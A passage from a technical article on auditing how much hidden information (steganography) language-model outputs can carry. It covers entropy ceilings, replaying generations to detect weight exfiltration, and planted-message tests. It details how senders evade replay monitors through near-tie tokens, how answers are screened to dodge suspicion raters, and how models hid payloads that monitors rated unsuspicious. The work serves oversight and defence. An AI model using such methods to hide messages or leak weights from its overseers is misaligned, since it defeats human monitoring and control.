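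The argument also limits senders who tolerate errors. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to remaining uncertainty, a sender who transmits n random bits and fails with probability e must satisfy

n ≤ (H(Y|X) + 1) / (1 − e).

With a ceiling of 783 bits and a failure rate of 1%, n can be at most 791.

A sender who accepts some risk of detection can exceed the entropy of the cover distribution. If the divergence D(P_C‖P_S) over the whole answer may reach a small value of ε bits, the ceiling becomes approximately

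H(Y|X) + σ √(2 ln 2 · ε),

where σ is the standard deviation of the surprisal of whole answers. The sender gains entropy by making unlikely texts a little more common. The gain is proportional to the size of the shift, but the divergence grows with its square, so the first extra bits are cheap.

A reply with a hundred independent choices, each among four options with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, has an entropy of 175 bits and a σ of 8.3 bits. A divergence of 0.1 bits, which is hard to detect, raises the ceiling to 178 bits, and a divergence of 1 bit raises it to about 184. If the total divergence stays fixed as the text gets longer, the extra bits grow with the square root of the length, while the entropy grows in proportion to the length. A small permitted divergence therefore hardly changes the rate for long texts.

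### How close hiding schemes come

A ceiling is of little use if it is far above what a sender could achieve. Pang and Bai compared the minimum rates proved for several schemes, as functions of the entropy H per token. All these schemes assume the sender and receiver share a key and the exact model. The table adds the value of each formula at H = 1 and the measured utilisation, which is the share of the available information that carried payload. Pang and Bai measured utilisation on Llama 3, and Yan and Murawaki measured it on GPT-2.

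| Scheme | Proved minimum, bits per token | At H = 1 | Llama 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range coding (2026) | none | – | – | 99.98% |
| List decoding (2026) | H − √(λ/2ᴺ)/ln 2 | 0.995 | 99% | – |
| SparSamp (2025) | none | – | 93% | 97% |
| Shimmer (2025) | ⅔H − ⅕ | 0.47 | 72% | – |
| Group (2025) | H − log₂(1 + H ln 2) − 0.0861 | 0.15 | 58% | – |
| Meteor (2021) | ½H − ½ | 0 | 54% | 72% |
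| Discop (2023) | min-entropy | varies | 48% | 39% |

In the second row, λ sets how small the chance of failure must be, and 2ᴺ is the number of candidate messages the scheme tracks. Min-entropy is the surprisal of the most likely token. For the four synonyms with unequal probabilities, the min-entropy is 1 bit and the entropy is 1.75 bits. A variant of Discop that rearranges the tokens does much better, reaching 77% on Llama 3 and 95% on GPT-2.

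The older schemes lose the most entropy because they recover the payload from each token separately and waste whatever is left over. When one token has nearly all the probability, as is common in modern models, they can waste all the entropy available at that step. The newer schemes accumulate information over several tokens.

The proof for list decoding has a gap. It bounds a sum of squared errors, each weighted by a token's probability, and then applies the same bound to the unweighted sum. The unweighted sum is larger, so the bound may not hold, and the loss could exceed 0.005 bits per token when the text contains unlikely tokens. The measured 99% doesn't depend on the proof.

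A few measurements come out above 100%. Yan and Murawaki report 100.43% for messages of 4,096 bits, and the payload that Pang and Bai hid in Qwen2's text slightly exceeds the average entropy in their table. Both results are consistent with the ceiling, because it applies to the expected entropy, and any finite sample of texts can be slightly more surprising than average.

Schemes that approach the ceiling while keeping the distribution intact are a recent achievement. Gaure and colleagues tested a simpler scheme that slightly distorts the probabilities. Their test compares the surprisal of the tokens with the entropy of the distributions they came from, using the statistic

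z = |Σₜ (Hₜ − hₜ)| / √(Σₜ Var hₜ),

where Hₜ is the entropy at step t and hₜ the surprisal of the token drawn there. Honest sampling keeps z small. The scheme's output did not begin to look like honest sampling until its rate dropped below 0.5 bits per token, less than half of the 1.15 available. An auditor who has computed the entropy ceiling already has the probabilities this test needs, though a sender who reproduces the model's distribution exactly will pass it.

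The entropy is close to the true capacity when the sender controls the sampling and shares a key and the model with the receiver. To justify a lower figure, an auditor has to show that the sender lacks one of those advantages.

### Who draws the tokens

In *Shimmer*, Bai, Pang and colleagues (2025) use the term "sampler" for the part of a generative model that draws the tokens. All the randomness enters there, so someone who controls the sampler by running the model on their own computer can use almost all the entropy.

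Ordinary samplers may have less randomness than the token probabilities suggest. *Steganography Without Modification* considers a sender who leaves the software alone and chooses only its seed. A 32-bit seed allows at most 2³² different answers to a prompt, so this sender can convey at most 32 bits per answer, even if the token entropies add up to 300 bits. The sender can nearly reach that limit. When the receiver knew the prompt, the researchers recovered the seed from 300 tokens with up to 100% accuracy, depending on the model and the type of text. A sender who can replace the sampler does not face the 32-bit limit.

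The situation is different when the sender is the model itself and an honest sampler draws the tokens. The model can influence the text only through the probabilities, and the sampler's randomness then acts as noise. The entropy of the output divides into

H(Y|X) = I(M;Y|X) + H(Y|X,M),

where the first term on the right is the information carried and the second is the noise.

Suppose four tokens, A, B, C and D, are equally likely in ordinary text, which gives 2 bits of entropy per token. To send a 0, the model picks A or B with equal probability, and to send a 1, it picks C or D in the same way. If zeros and ones are equally common, each token still appears a quarter of the time, so a reader who has only the text sees nothing unusual. The receiver learns 1 bit from each token. The other bit, which determines the choice within each pair, comes from random sampling and carries no hidden information.

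The model could send 2 bits instead by giving the token that encodes the message a probability of 100%. That removes the noise, and the text still contains all four tokens equally often. But anyone who looks at the probabilities will see one certain token instead of the expected four equally likely ones.

An auditor who computes the ceiling from the model's output probabilities can set it too low. The payload must already be in the model's input or weights, so those probabilities are conditional on it, and adding up their entropies gives the noise, H(Y|X,M), instead of H(Y|X). This estimate falls as the payload grows. In the example, the auditor would measure 1 bit per token when the payload is 1 bit, and zero when it is 2 bits. To get the correct 2 bits, the auditor has to average the probabilities over the possible payloads before computing the entropy, or measure a version of the model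 that has no payload to send.

*Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a model trained to hide information in this way. The researchers added a few layers to a frozen language model and trained them to approximate a minimum-entropy coupling. A coupling pairs payloads with texts while preserving the distribution of each. The minimum-entropy coupling makes the pairing as little random as possible, and gives the highest capacity of any scheme that is perfectly undetectable from the text. The trained model encoded random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so each secret took about 71 tokens.

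The researchers then trained classifiers to separate its output from ordinary output. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random payload-bearing example above a random ordinary one, so random guessing scores 0.5. A classifier that used features of the text reached only 0.62, while one that used the logits, the raw scores from which the software computes the probabilities, reached 1.00. The four-token example suggests that this is because a model can't use much of the entropy to carry a payload through an honest sampler without making its probabilities visibly depend on the payload.

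The rate of 1.8 bits per token counts all the bits sent, including the 12.8% that the receiver got wrong. If the errors were independent, each bit sent carried 0.45 bits of information by Shannon's formula for a noisy channel. That is about 57 bits per secret, or 0.8 bits per token. After the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrase the text, the error rate rose to 48.7%, which by the same formula leaves less than 0.1 bits of information per secret.

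An auditor who knows the cover distribution can also use token probabilities to put an upper limit on how much hidden information such a model carries. If no payload multiplies the probability of any token by more than a factor β, the hidden information cannot exceed log₂ β bits per token. For example, if no token's probability rises by more than 10%, the model can hide at most 0.14 bits per token. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Silva, Sala and Gabrys, 2024) studied senders who must respect such a limit on β and receivers who have only a compressed copy of the model or none at all. The senders could transmit reliably once β reached 2, which corresponds to a limit of 1 bit per token. With the better encodings, raising β beyond 3 helped little.

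### When the right probabilities are missing

Outside auditors often can't read the probabilities at all. If the provider reveals only the most likely tokens at each step, the auditor can calculate an upper bound by assuming the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other tokens. If the revealed tokens leave out a fraction r of the probability, and the vocabulary has V other tokens, those tokens add at most r log₂(V/r) bits to the entropy. For r = 1% and V = 100,000, that is 0.23 bits per token, more than a third of the entropy measured for Llama 3.

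An auditor who has only the text needs a second model to score it, and the choice of model affects the result. *Shorthand for Thought* calculated entropies for the QwQ-32B traces twice, first with QwQ-32B itself and then with a related model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The related model gave higher values for every kind of token, from 1.36 bits for predictable continuations of common phrases to 1.98 bits for tokens outside such phrases. The two sets of values had correlations of 0.77 to 0.84, so largely the same tokens were uncertain under both models.

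The second model's entropies happened to be too high there, which is safe for a ceiling, but they could have been too low. Suppose the audited model chooses evenly among four synonyms, and the reference model gives one of them 97% and the others 1% each. The reference model's entropy is 0.24 bits, while the true figure is 2. The auditor should instead use the reference model's average surprisal on the audited model's outputs, which is 5 bits here. This average equals the true entropy plus the divergence between the two models, so in expectation it is never too low, though a poor reference model makes the ceiling loose.

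Even a correct ceiling applies only to the model version and the kinds of prompt that the auditor measured. *DLER* (2025) compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. One method of training for shorter reasoning had markedly reduced the number of high-entropy tokens, while another had slightly increased it. Entropy can also change partway through an answer. Yang and colleagues found that after it has fallen, inserting unexpected text into the context raises it again.

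A model could therefore increase its own ceiling by writing longer or more varied answers. If it learned to do so in training, the auditor would measure the higher entropy as the model's ordinary behaviour. The result would still be a valid upper bound, but the auditor would need measurements of an earlier version on the same prompts to notice that the room for hidden information had grown.

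## A lower ceiling from re-running generation with the same randomness

The entropy ceiling applies to a sender who can steer every draw the sampler makes. An auditor can remove most of that freedom by recording the seed and re-running the generation. Given the same seed, prompt and settings, a trusted copy of the model should produce the same answer token for token, so any difference is suspect. In practice, honest re-runs differ slightly, and a sender who wants to escape notice has to hide the payload in differences that could pass for honest ones.

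*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a measurement. It is the work on stolen weights discussed earlier, under a slightly different title, and considers a thief who controls the server that runs the model.

### Replaying an answer

The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer to the trusted copy in a single pass, which gives the token probabilities at every position. Rinberg and colleagues put the throughput of this pass at three to ten times that of generating the answer. Each position uses the answer's actual earlier tokens, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the later ones.

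The auditor then works out which token the seed prescribes. Many servers draw tokens with the Gumbel-max method. They add a random number gᵢ, generated from the seed, to the raw score ℓᵢ of each token i, and output the token with the highest total:

t = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T gᵢ),

where T is the temperature. The random numbers follow a distribution (the Gumbel distribution) that makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires.

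Suppose the scores for "quick", "fast", "rapid" and "swift" are the natural logarithms of their earlier probabilities, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The temperature is 1, and the seed gives the random numbers 0.30, 1.01, −0.20 and 0.40. Adding these to the scores gives totals of −0.393, −0.376, −2.279 and −1.679, so "fast" wins by only 0.017. A small error in the scores would make "quick" the winner.

### Where the noise comes from

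Such errors occur because computers store numbers to limited precision, which makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

According to Rinberg and colleagues, the order changes most often because of batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and how it divides the arithmetic depends on how many there are. Different chips and software also change the order. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can send a token to a different sub-network, which changes the scores much more.

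Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They merged the answers into a tree that branches wherever answers diverge. About 95% of the points in the tree had only one continuation. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own hardware, 99.8% did.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a companion study on checking whether providers run the model they advertise, found that over 98% of tokens matched on replay. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three alternatives. The size of the noise depended heavily on the hardware and software. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the study measured how far the server's token fell behind the one the auditor expected. When both sides used the same chip and software, that gap stayed below about 0.01 for 99.9% of tokens. That bound rose to 4.02 with an older chip on the server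 and to 5.24 with different software. An auditor whose chip or software differs from the server's therefore has to accept many more tokens as honest.

### From likelihoods to a ceiling

Rinberg and colleagues define a token's fixed-seed likelihood as the probability, over this numerical noise, that an honest run with the recorded seed would return it. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, give a simple form of the score used to estimate it:

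s = ln Φ(−Δ / (σ√2)),

where Δ is the gap between the token's total and the winner's, σ is the assumed size of the noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The winner has a gap of zero and a score of ln ½ = −0.69. The admissible set A_t(τ) contains every token at position t that scores at least τ. A sender who stays within these sets can convey at most

Σₜ log₂ |A_t(τ)| bits.

This holds because a choice among k tokens has an entropy of at most log₂ k, however the sender makes it.

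Suppose the auditor sets τ at −5, which corresponds to a likelihood of 0.7%. With σ = 0.02, "fast" has a likelihood of 50%, "quick" has 27%, and "rapid" and "swift" have almost none, so two words are admissible and the position can carry 1 bit. With σ = 1, "rapid" and "swift" have likelihoods of 9% and 18%, so all four words are admissible and the position can carry 2 bits. That is more than the 1.75 bits of entropy the position had before anyone recorded the seed. An auditor who overestimates the noise can therefore get a replay ceiling that is no lower than the entropy ceiling.

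The ceiling depends on how many positions have more than one admissible token. The match rate of over 98% doesn't determine that number, because a token can match even where other tokens were admissible. For a simple bound, suppose that 2% of positions have two admissible tokens and the rest have one. The ceiling is then 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token, or 10 bits in a 500-token answer. With three admissible tokens at those positions, it is 16 bits. At the entropy measured for Llama 3, the same answer could have carried about 310 bits.

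The real share can be higher than 2%. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested four models with σ = 1 and τ = −5 and found that the runner-up's score was within 0.1 of the winner's at 3.0% to 4.7% of positions, depending on the model. Their threshold accepts tokens that score up to 4.3 below the winner, so the share of positions with a choice must have been higher still. A sender can also steer towards wording with more near-ties. The auditor should therefore compute the sets on the answers under audit, not rely on an average from honest ones. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much choice the most favourable prompts would leave.

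### The 0.5% figure

For their main experiment, Rinberg and colleagues took 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens with four open models of 3 to 30 billion parameters. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they report that replay cuts the information a thief can extract to less than 0.5%, which slows the theft by a factor of more than 200.

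The percentage is a share of log₂ of the vocabulary size, which the paper puts at about 16 bits per token. So 0.5% is 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits in 500 tokens, four times the simple bound above. Comparing against 16 bits also makes the method look better than it is, since a thief could send that much per token only by writing gibberish. Newer chat models have measured entropies of 0.62 to 1.56 bits per token, which is 8 to 20 times the 0.08-bit ceiling.

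The result depends on a second test. About 0.1% of honest tokens received the worst possible likelihood score, so Rinberg and colleagues also checked each token's rank in the model's raw scores. They call a low-likelihood token "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it does not. With a rank cutoff of 8, they allow log₂ 8 = 3 bits for each suspicious token. They considered only settings that mark fewer than 0.5% of tokens as suspicious.

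At that limit, the allowance is 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 bits per token. This figure leaves out the information a sender can encode by choosing which positions get a suspicious token. That choice can carry up to h(0.005) = 0.045 bits per token, where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The full allowance should therefore be 0.06 bits per token.

The paper's abstract gives the false-positive rate for the headline result as 10⁻² (1%), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻²% (0.01%). A false positive is an honest token marked as dangerous. In a 500-token answer, the chance of at least one false positive is 99% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower.

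Later results support the lower rate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the same rule to 250 honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B, then drew 1,000 random sequences of 250 answers from that pool. In 98.4% of the sequences, at least one answer contained a dangerous token. This implies that about four of the 250 answers contained one. The 250 answers had about 52,000 tokens, so if each of the four contained one dangerous token, the rate was 0.008%. At a rate of 1%, most of the answers would have contained one.

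### Receivers without the seed

The calculations so far allow for a receiver who knows the seed and therefore knows which positions offered a choice. To a receiver who doesn't know the seed, the tokens that the seed forced look like noise. Rinberg and colleagues give two limits for this second case in terms of p, the share of positions that have q admissible tokens.

Their Theorem 5.3 assumes that the sender can examine only a limited number of possible continuations, and gives a limit just above p log₂ q, or 0.02 bits per token in the simple example. Theorem 5.2 adds a stricter condition, under which a trusted system releases the randomness for each token only after the server has committed to the previous one. The limit should therefore be lower. As printed, it is

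log₂ q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) log₂(q − 1).

With p = 0.02 and q = 2, this gives 0.86 bits per token, 43 times the limit it should improve on.

The error comes from a theorem in the paper's appendix, which treats forced tokens as always wrong when they actually behave like random symbols. A two-symbol channel that always delivers the wrong symbol carries a full bit, because the receiver can reverse it, while one that delivers random symbols carries nothing. The printed formula therefore gives 1 bit per token even when p = 0 and no position offers a choice. At p = ½, it gives zero, although the correct capacity is 0.19 bits.

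A random symbol is wrong only (q − 1)/q of the time. In the example, the error rate is therefore 0.98 × ½ = 0.49, and the capacity is 1 − h(0.49) ≈ 0.0003 bits per token, or about a seventh of a bit in 500 tokens. This figure holds only if the sender learns the randomness one token at a time. A sender who knew all the forced tokens in advance could choose an encoding that already agrees with them, a method used in some computer memories with faulty cells, and recover nearly 0.02 bits per token.

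### What a replay leaves out

A replay compares the server's output with the model's, so it cannot reveal a payload that the model itself produces. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no protection when the model reveals its weights as intended behaviour. The model described earlier that learned to encode 128-bit secrets would also pass, because a trusted copy given the same prompt and seed would choose the same tokens and so encode the same secret. For such models, the auditor has to use the entropy ceiling instead.

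The sender must also have no control over the seed. The seed-choosing sender described earlier would cause no mismatches but could still convey up to 32 bits per answer, about three times the 10 bits in the simple bound. Rinberg and colleagues let outside attackers set the seed in their threat model, but state in their appendix on trust assumptions that no adversary may influence it. An outside accomplice's choice of seed can't carry information that only the server has, but it could help the accomplice and the sender find prompts with unusually many near-ties.

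The ceiling also covers only the text, not timing or other side channels. It requires a log of every prompt, answer and seed, and the attacker must not be able to alter that log. If the auditor replays only a sample of the answers, the attacker must not be able to predict which ones. When 1% of answers carry a payload, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, but the auditor still has to recognise it.

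### Payloads the size of the noise

Payloads are hard to recognise because honest answers can contain mismatches too. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model, so they built a monitor that accumulates evidence over many answers. For each answer, it records whether any mismatch had a gap above each of seven thresholds. The evidence grows when gaps exceed these thresholds more often than in honest traffic. The monitor has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs, provided the prompts and equipment stay the same as in calibration.

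In the first test, a sender who did not know the seed tried to hide 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token. The monitor detected this sender in every trial, typically after 6 to 14 answers. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine their rule's flags on individual tokens. Used as an alarm that goes off at the first dangerous token, the rule never detected the sender, because the sender chose only high-ranking tokens. But it went off in every trial with honest answers.

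A sender who knew the seed did much better by using only near-ties. The table shows three hidden rates for each model and the share of trials in which the monitor raised an alarm within 250 answers.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Hidden rates, bits per token | Trials with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 0.007, 0.018, 0.036 | 0%, 46%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 0.010, 0.026, 0.047 | 6%, 100%, 100% |
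| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 0.007, 0.017, 0.030 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 0.010, 0.024, 0.046 | 0%, 0%, 2% |

The sender could hide more information in the outputs of noisier models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.030 bits per token adds up to about 2,100 bits over 250 answers, with no alarm in any trial. This rate is above the simple bound of 0.02, so an auditor should measure a model's near-ties before using that bound. The experiment assumed that the receiver could see the probabilities of the leading tokens, which some commercial services do not reveal.

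### The cost of removing the noise

If a server's arithmetic were exactly reproducible, every admissible set would contain one token and the replay ceiling would be zero. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that relies on such reproducibility and settles disputes by checking whether two outputs are identical. According to *Vosti* (2026), several widely used software packages, including vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes in which a request's result doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. *Vosti* verifies in advance that the software is deterministic, so it doesn't need to replay each request to check this. An auditor who suspects tampering would still need the replay, because a tampered server may not be running the verified software.

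*LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate tokens in the ordinary way, recompute them in batches of a fixed shape, and release them to the user only if the two versions agree. If they differ, the server goes back and corrects them. Higher precision also helps. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites evidence that 32-bit arithmetic varies less than the usual 16-bit formats, though it needs more memory and computation.

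Fixing the seed alone does not guarantee that a re-run will reproduce the original output. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated runs with the same model, input and seed matched the original token for token. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time replayed exactly, but notes that commercially hosted models vary even at a temperature of zero.

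A mathematical proof that the server did the correct computation would remove the need for replay, but it takes far longer. *Seal, Then Sample* produced a proof for Llama-2-70B that took 46 seconds to check, but the whole process took 13.9 hours for a single inference, even though the proof covered only a sample of the model's layers.

Replay needs only one pass through the model, but the auditor must have the weights and, at temperatures above zero, the seeds. An outsider can check open models at a temperature of zero without the provider's help, as the 2026 conference version of *DiFR* points out. At higher temperatures, the provider has to share or log its seeds. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept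 any proposal that is likely enough, which could enlarge the admissible sets unless the auditor also replays the small model.

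## Planting test messages and counting what is recovered

Entropy and replay give an auditor upper limits on hidden information, but a real sender and receiver may pass far less. To find out how much a particular pair can pass, the auditor can give the sender a secret message to hide in an ordinary answer and check whether the receiver recovers it.

### The procedure

Roger and Greenblatt described the procedure in 2023. The auditor draws a random string of n bits, M, and gives it to the sender together with an ordinary request. The sender writes an answer that fulfils the request and hides M. Another model may then paraphrase the answer, to test how much of M survives that defence. The receiver sees the request and the final text but not M, and returns a guess, M̂. The auditor repeats this with a new request and string each time, and records f, the share of strings that the receiver gets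 completely right.

M has to be random, because a receiver could guess a predictable message without reading the text. The auditor also has to score how well the answers do the task, before and after paraphrasing, and compare them with answers written with no message to hide. Otherwise the sender could just print the message. A paraphraser as capable as the sender might decode the hidden message and carry it over into the new text, so Roger and Greenblatt mostly used the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo to paraphrase GPT-4's answers.

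### Turning recovered messages into bits

If the receiver recovers half of all six-bit messages, each answer carries less than 3 bits (half of six) because, as with Shannon's noisy line, the receiver doesn't know which guesses are right.

To get the correct figure, start from the n bits of uncertainty in a random message and subtract what remains after the guess. The true message equals the guess with probability f. Suppose that a failure scrambles the message entirely, so that each of the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings is then equally likely and has probability (1 − f)/(2ⁿ − 1). The remaining uncertainty is the entropy of this distribution, which gives the formula that Roger and Greenblatt use:

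C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)].

For n = 6 and f = 0.5, the receiver has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the guess is right. In the half of cases where it is wrong, 63 candidates remain, which adds ½ × log₂ 63 = 2.99 bits. C is therefore 6 − 1 − 2.99 ≈ 2.0 bits. The product nf would be correct if the receiver always knew which messages had failed. It exceeds C by at most 1 bit, so the difference matters mainly for short messages.

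Real failures rarely scramble a message completely. But by Fano's inequality, used earlier to limit senders who tolerate errors, no pattern of errors with the same f leaves more uncertainty than complete scrambling. The mutual information between M and M̂ is therefore at least C. The text may hold more, because the receiver can lose information in reducing it to a single guess, and a better sender might have put more in. So C is a lower bound on capacity, apart from sampling error in f.

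The bound can be very loose. Suppose a receiver always gets exactly one bit of a 30-bit message wrong, and each bit is equally likely to be the wrong one. No message arrives intact, so f is zero and C is practically zero. But what the receiver gets narrows the original message to 30 candidates, so the mutual information is 30 − log₂ 30 = 25.1 bits.

Roger and Greenblatt also tried scoring each bit separately, with the formula

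C = n − Σᵢ h(eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the error rate of bit i and h is the entropy of a yes-or-no event, as before. This gives 23.7 bits in the example. It does badly when messages arrive either whole or not at all. If half of all 30-bit messages arrive intact and the rest turn into random bits, each bit is wrong a quarter of the time. The separate scores add up to only 5.7 bits, whereas the first formula gives 14. Both formulas are lower bounds, so an auditor can calculate both and use the larger, with some allowance for sampling error. A third method, which counts how many bits are wrong in each message, handles both examples, but it found 0.1 bits in a trial with 256 purely random messages. Such errors come from small samples and need a separate correction.

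Papers on hiding schemes, including Pang and Bai's, often report the share of bits the receiver recovers correctly. Guessing gets 50% of the bits right, so 75% accuracy corresponds to only 0.19 bits of information per bit sent, if the errors are independent.

### The tests of 2023

Roger and Greenblatt applied the procedure to 256 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 254 questions from AQUA-RAT, a set of mathematics problems. They tried six hiding schemes. Two slightly changed the token probabilities of Llama-2-7B-Chat, as watermarking methods do to label machine-written text. For the other four, they instructed GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 to hide the message. In two of these, they supplied the code, using the stated ages and stock introductions described earlier. In the last two, the model had to find its own way to hide a 30-bit message in its answer, and it often did so by inventing a name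 or an acronym.

Several schemes carried multiple bits per answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing nearly always cut this to less than 2 bits, and only the schemes that damaged the answers most still carried more than 1 bit. On the mathematics questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers averaged 748 characters, so 2 bits per answer is about 2.7 bits per kilobyte, which the paper rounds to 3.

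The better of two paraphrasing prompts included the user's request and an instruction to keep only what was relevant. On the mathematics questions, the paraphrased answers kept almost all of GPT-4's quality advantage over GPT-3.5-Turbo. On the general instructions, paraphrasing lowered the scores of both models' answers by 8%.

Individual leaks can be large even when the average is only 2 bits per answer. By the formula, a 30-bit message that arrives intact in 8% of answers also averages 2 bits. In one published example, the user asked for a password and the model gave the payload as its answer. The paraphraser reworded the sentence around the password but left the password unchanged, as it would have left a genuine one. An auditor worried about the theft of short secrets should therefore report f and n as well as the average.

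Roger and Greenblatt explain why such payloads are hard to remove. A message gets through when the paraphraser misses it and the receiver spots it. If each independently spots an n-bit message with probability q, the average payload is about nq(1 − q) bits. For a 30-bit message, that is 7.5 bits when q is 0.5 and still 2.7 bits when q is 0.9.

They also had a model rate how suspicious each answer looked, and penalised answers above a threshold. Senders could adapt by checking their answers before sending them and replacing any that looked suspicious with innocent ones. One scheme that did this still averaged 2 bits per answer after paraphrasing, incurred no penalty for suspicion, and lost only a little quality.

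### When a demonstrated rate is also a ceiling

A demonstrated rate is a lower bound on how much information can be hidden, but Roger and Greenblatt wanted an upper bound on how much any model could hide from a paraphraser. Their rate is an upper bound only if the testers' encoding schemes are at least as good as the ones the model could use.

They had some reason to assume this. Their schemes were programs, which could run hash functions, call language models repeatedly and share settings between sender and receiver. People can also spend hundreds of hours improving a program, whereas a model would have to find a scheme during training and carry it out as it writes. But they acknowledged that a more advanced model might exploit irregularities of language that people cannot easily describe. They also left out schemes aimed at the weaknesses of their paraphraser, reasoning that an overseer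 would train the paraphraser after the model's weights were fixed.

The assumption was clearly wrong when there was no paraphrasing. A six-bit payload uses less than 1% of the entropy measured in an average Llama 2 answer, whereas Pang and Bai's scheme uses nearly all the entropy available to it.

The assumption also looks doubtful for paraphrasing. Shportko's colour code, described earlier, has eight colours, which gives 3 bits per sentence. Part of the payload is in the sentence's meaning, which a paraphraser is supposed to keep. Shportko had Claude Sonnet 4 encode random colours in 300 passages of one to six sentences from excerpts of the novel *The Three-Body Problem*. The receiver named the right colour for 95.7% of the original sentences and 54.8% after another model paraphrased them, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing.

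Putting n = 3 and these frequencies into the formula gives 2.62 bits per sentence before paraphrasing and 0.74 after. The paper reports about 39 and 14 bits per kilobyte, but its calculation mixes two units. It uses the number of bits attempted per kilobyte as n and the share of single sentences recovered as f, which treats a whole kilobyte as one message that arrives complete 95.7% of the time. Working backwards from the printed rates gives about 14 coded sentences per kilobyte, and the chance of reading all of them correctly is only a little more than half. After paraphrasing, a kilobyte held about nine sentences, presumably because they had become longer.

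| | Before paraphrasing | After paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences decoded correctly | 95.7% | 54.8% |
| Bits per sentence | 2.62 | 0.74 |
| Bits per kilobyte, as printed | 39 | 14 |
| Bits per kilobyte, recalculated | 36 | 7 |

Even the recalculated 7 bits per kilobyte is more than twice the limit from 2023. The two tests are not equivalent, because Shportko's sender had no task to do and nobody scored the quality of the sentences. One example changes "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort", which a user would probably notice in a project report. Still, to defend a ceiling of 3 bits per kilobyte, an auditor would have to show that quality requirements rule out every scheme of this kind.

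### What current models can hide

In several of the older schemes, programs helped to hide the message. More recent tests measure how well models can hide messages themselves. Artur Zolkowski and colleagues found in 2025 that frontier models could pass hidden messages, and Artem Karpov and colleagues studied both prompted and trained models in the same year. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) compared three ways of getting a model to hide a message: giving it instructions with worked examples, rewarding it in reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning it on finished examples. They switched off the models' separate reasoning so that the models could not work out the code in private.

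Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, gave models only instructions. In one test, the sender hid four bits by choosing between two words at each of four places in the answer. The table combines results from both studies. The last column applies the formula to them, assuming all messages are equally likely.

| Sender | Method | Hidden message | Recovered | Bits per answer |
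|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | instructions and examples | ten values, each from 0 to 4 | 87% of values | 15.0 |
| Six open models | fine-tuning | nine values, each from 0 to 2 | 95% of values | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | reinforcement learning | ten bits | 99% of bits | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | instructions | four bits | 100% of messages | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | instructions | four bits | 99% of messages | 3.9 |
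| GPT-5.4-mini | instructions | four bits | 76% of messages | 2.3 |

The first three rows are from Schulz and colleagues. Qwen developed its own code and reached 99% within 140 steps of reinforcement learning. The six fine-tuned models, the largest with 975 billion parameters, took 500 to 2,100 steps to reach 95%.

Suspicion was low in several of these tests. For the first row, GPT-5-mini rated the answers 1.2 for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 10, although visible formatting, such as bold and italic sentences, carried the payload. The monitor didn't know about the code, and Schulz and colleagues point out that a monitor given the code could read the message directly. Removing the formatting would also destroy the message. In the four-word test, Gemini gave its own message-carrying answers a mean suspicion score of 0.47 out of 10, compared with 2.47 for ordinary answers.

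The length of the test message limits the rate that any such test can measure. When Tailor and colleagues lengthened GPT-5.4-mini's messages from two bits to five, recovery fell from 84% to 76%, but the rate rose from 1.1 to 3.0 bits per answer. An auditor should therefore lengthen the message until the rate stops rising. Every four-bit message that Gemini sent was recovered, so its true rate for that kind of code may well be higher than 4 bits per answer.

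A low score can also mean that the model didn't attempt the task. Schulz and colleagues left Claude models out of most of their tests because these models often refused to hide messages. A refusal counts as a failed recovery, but it doesn't show how much the model could hide if it complied.

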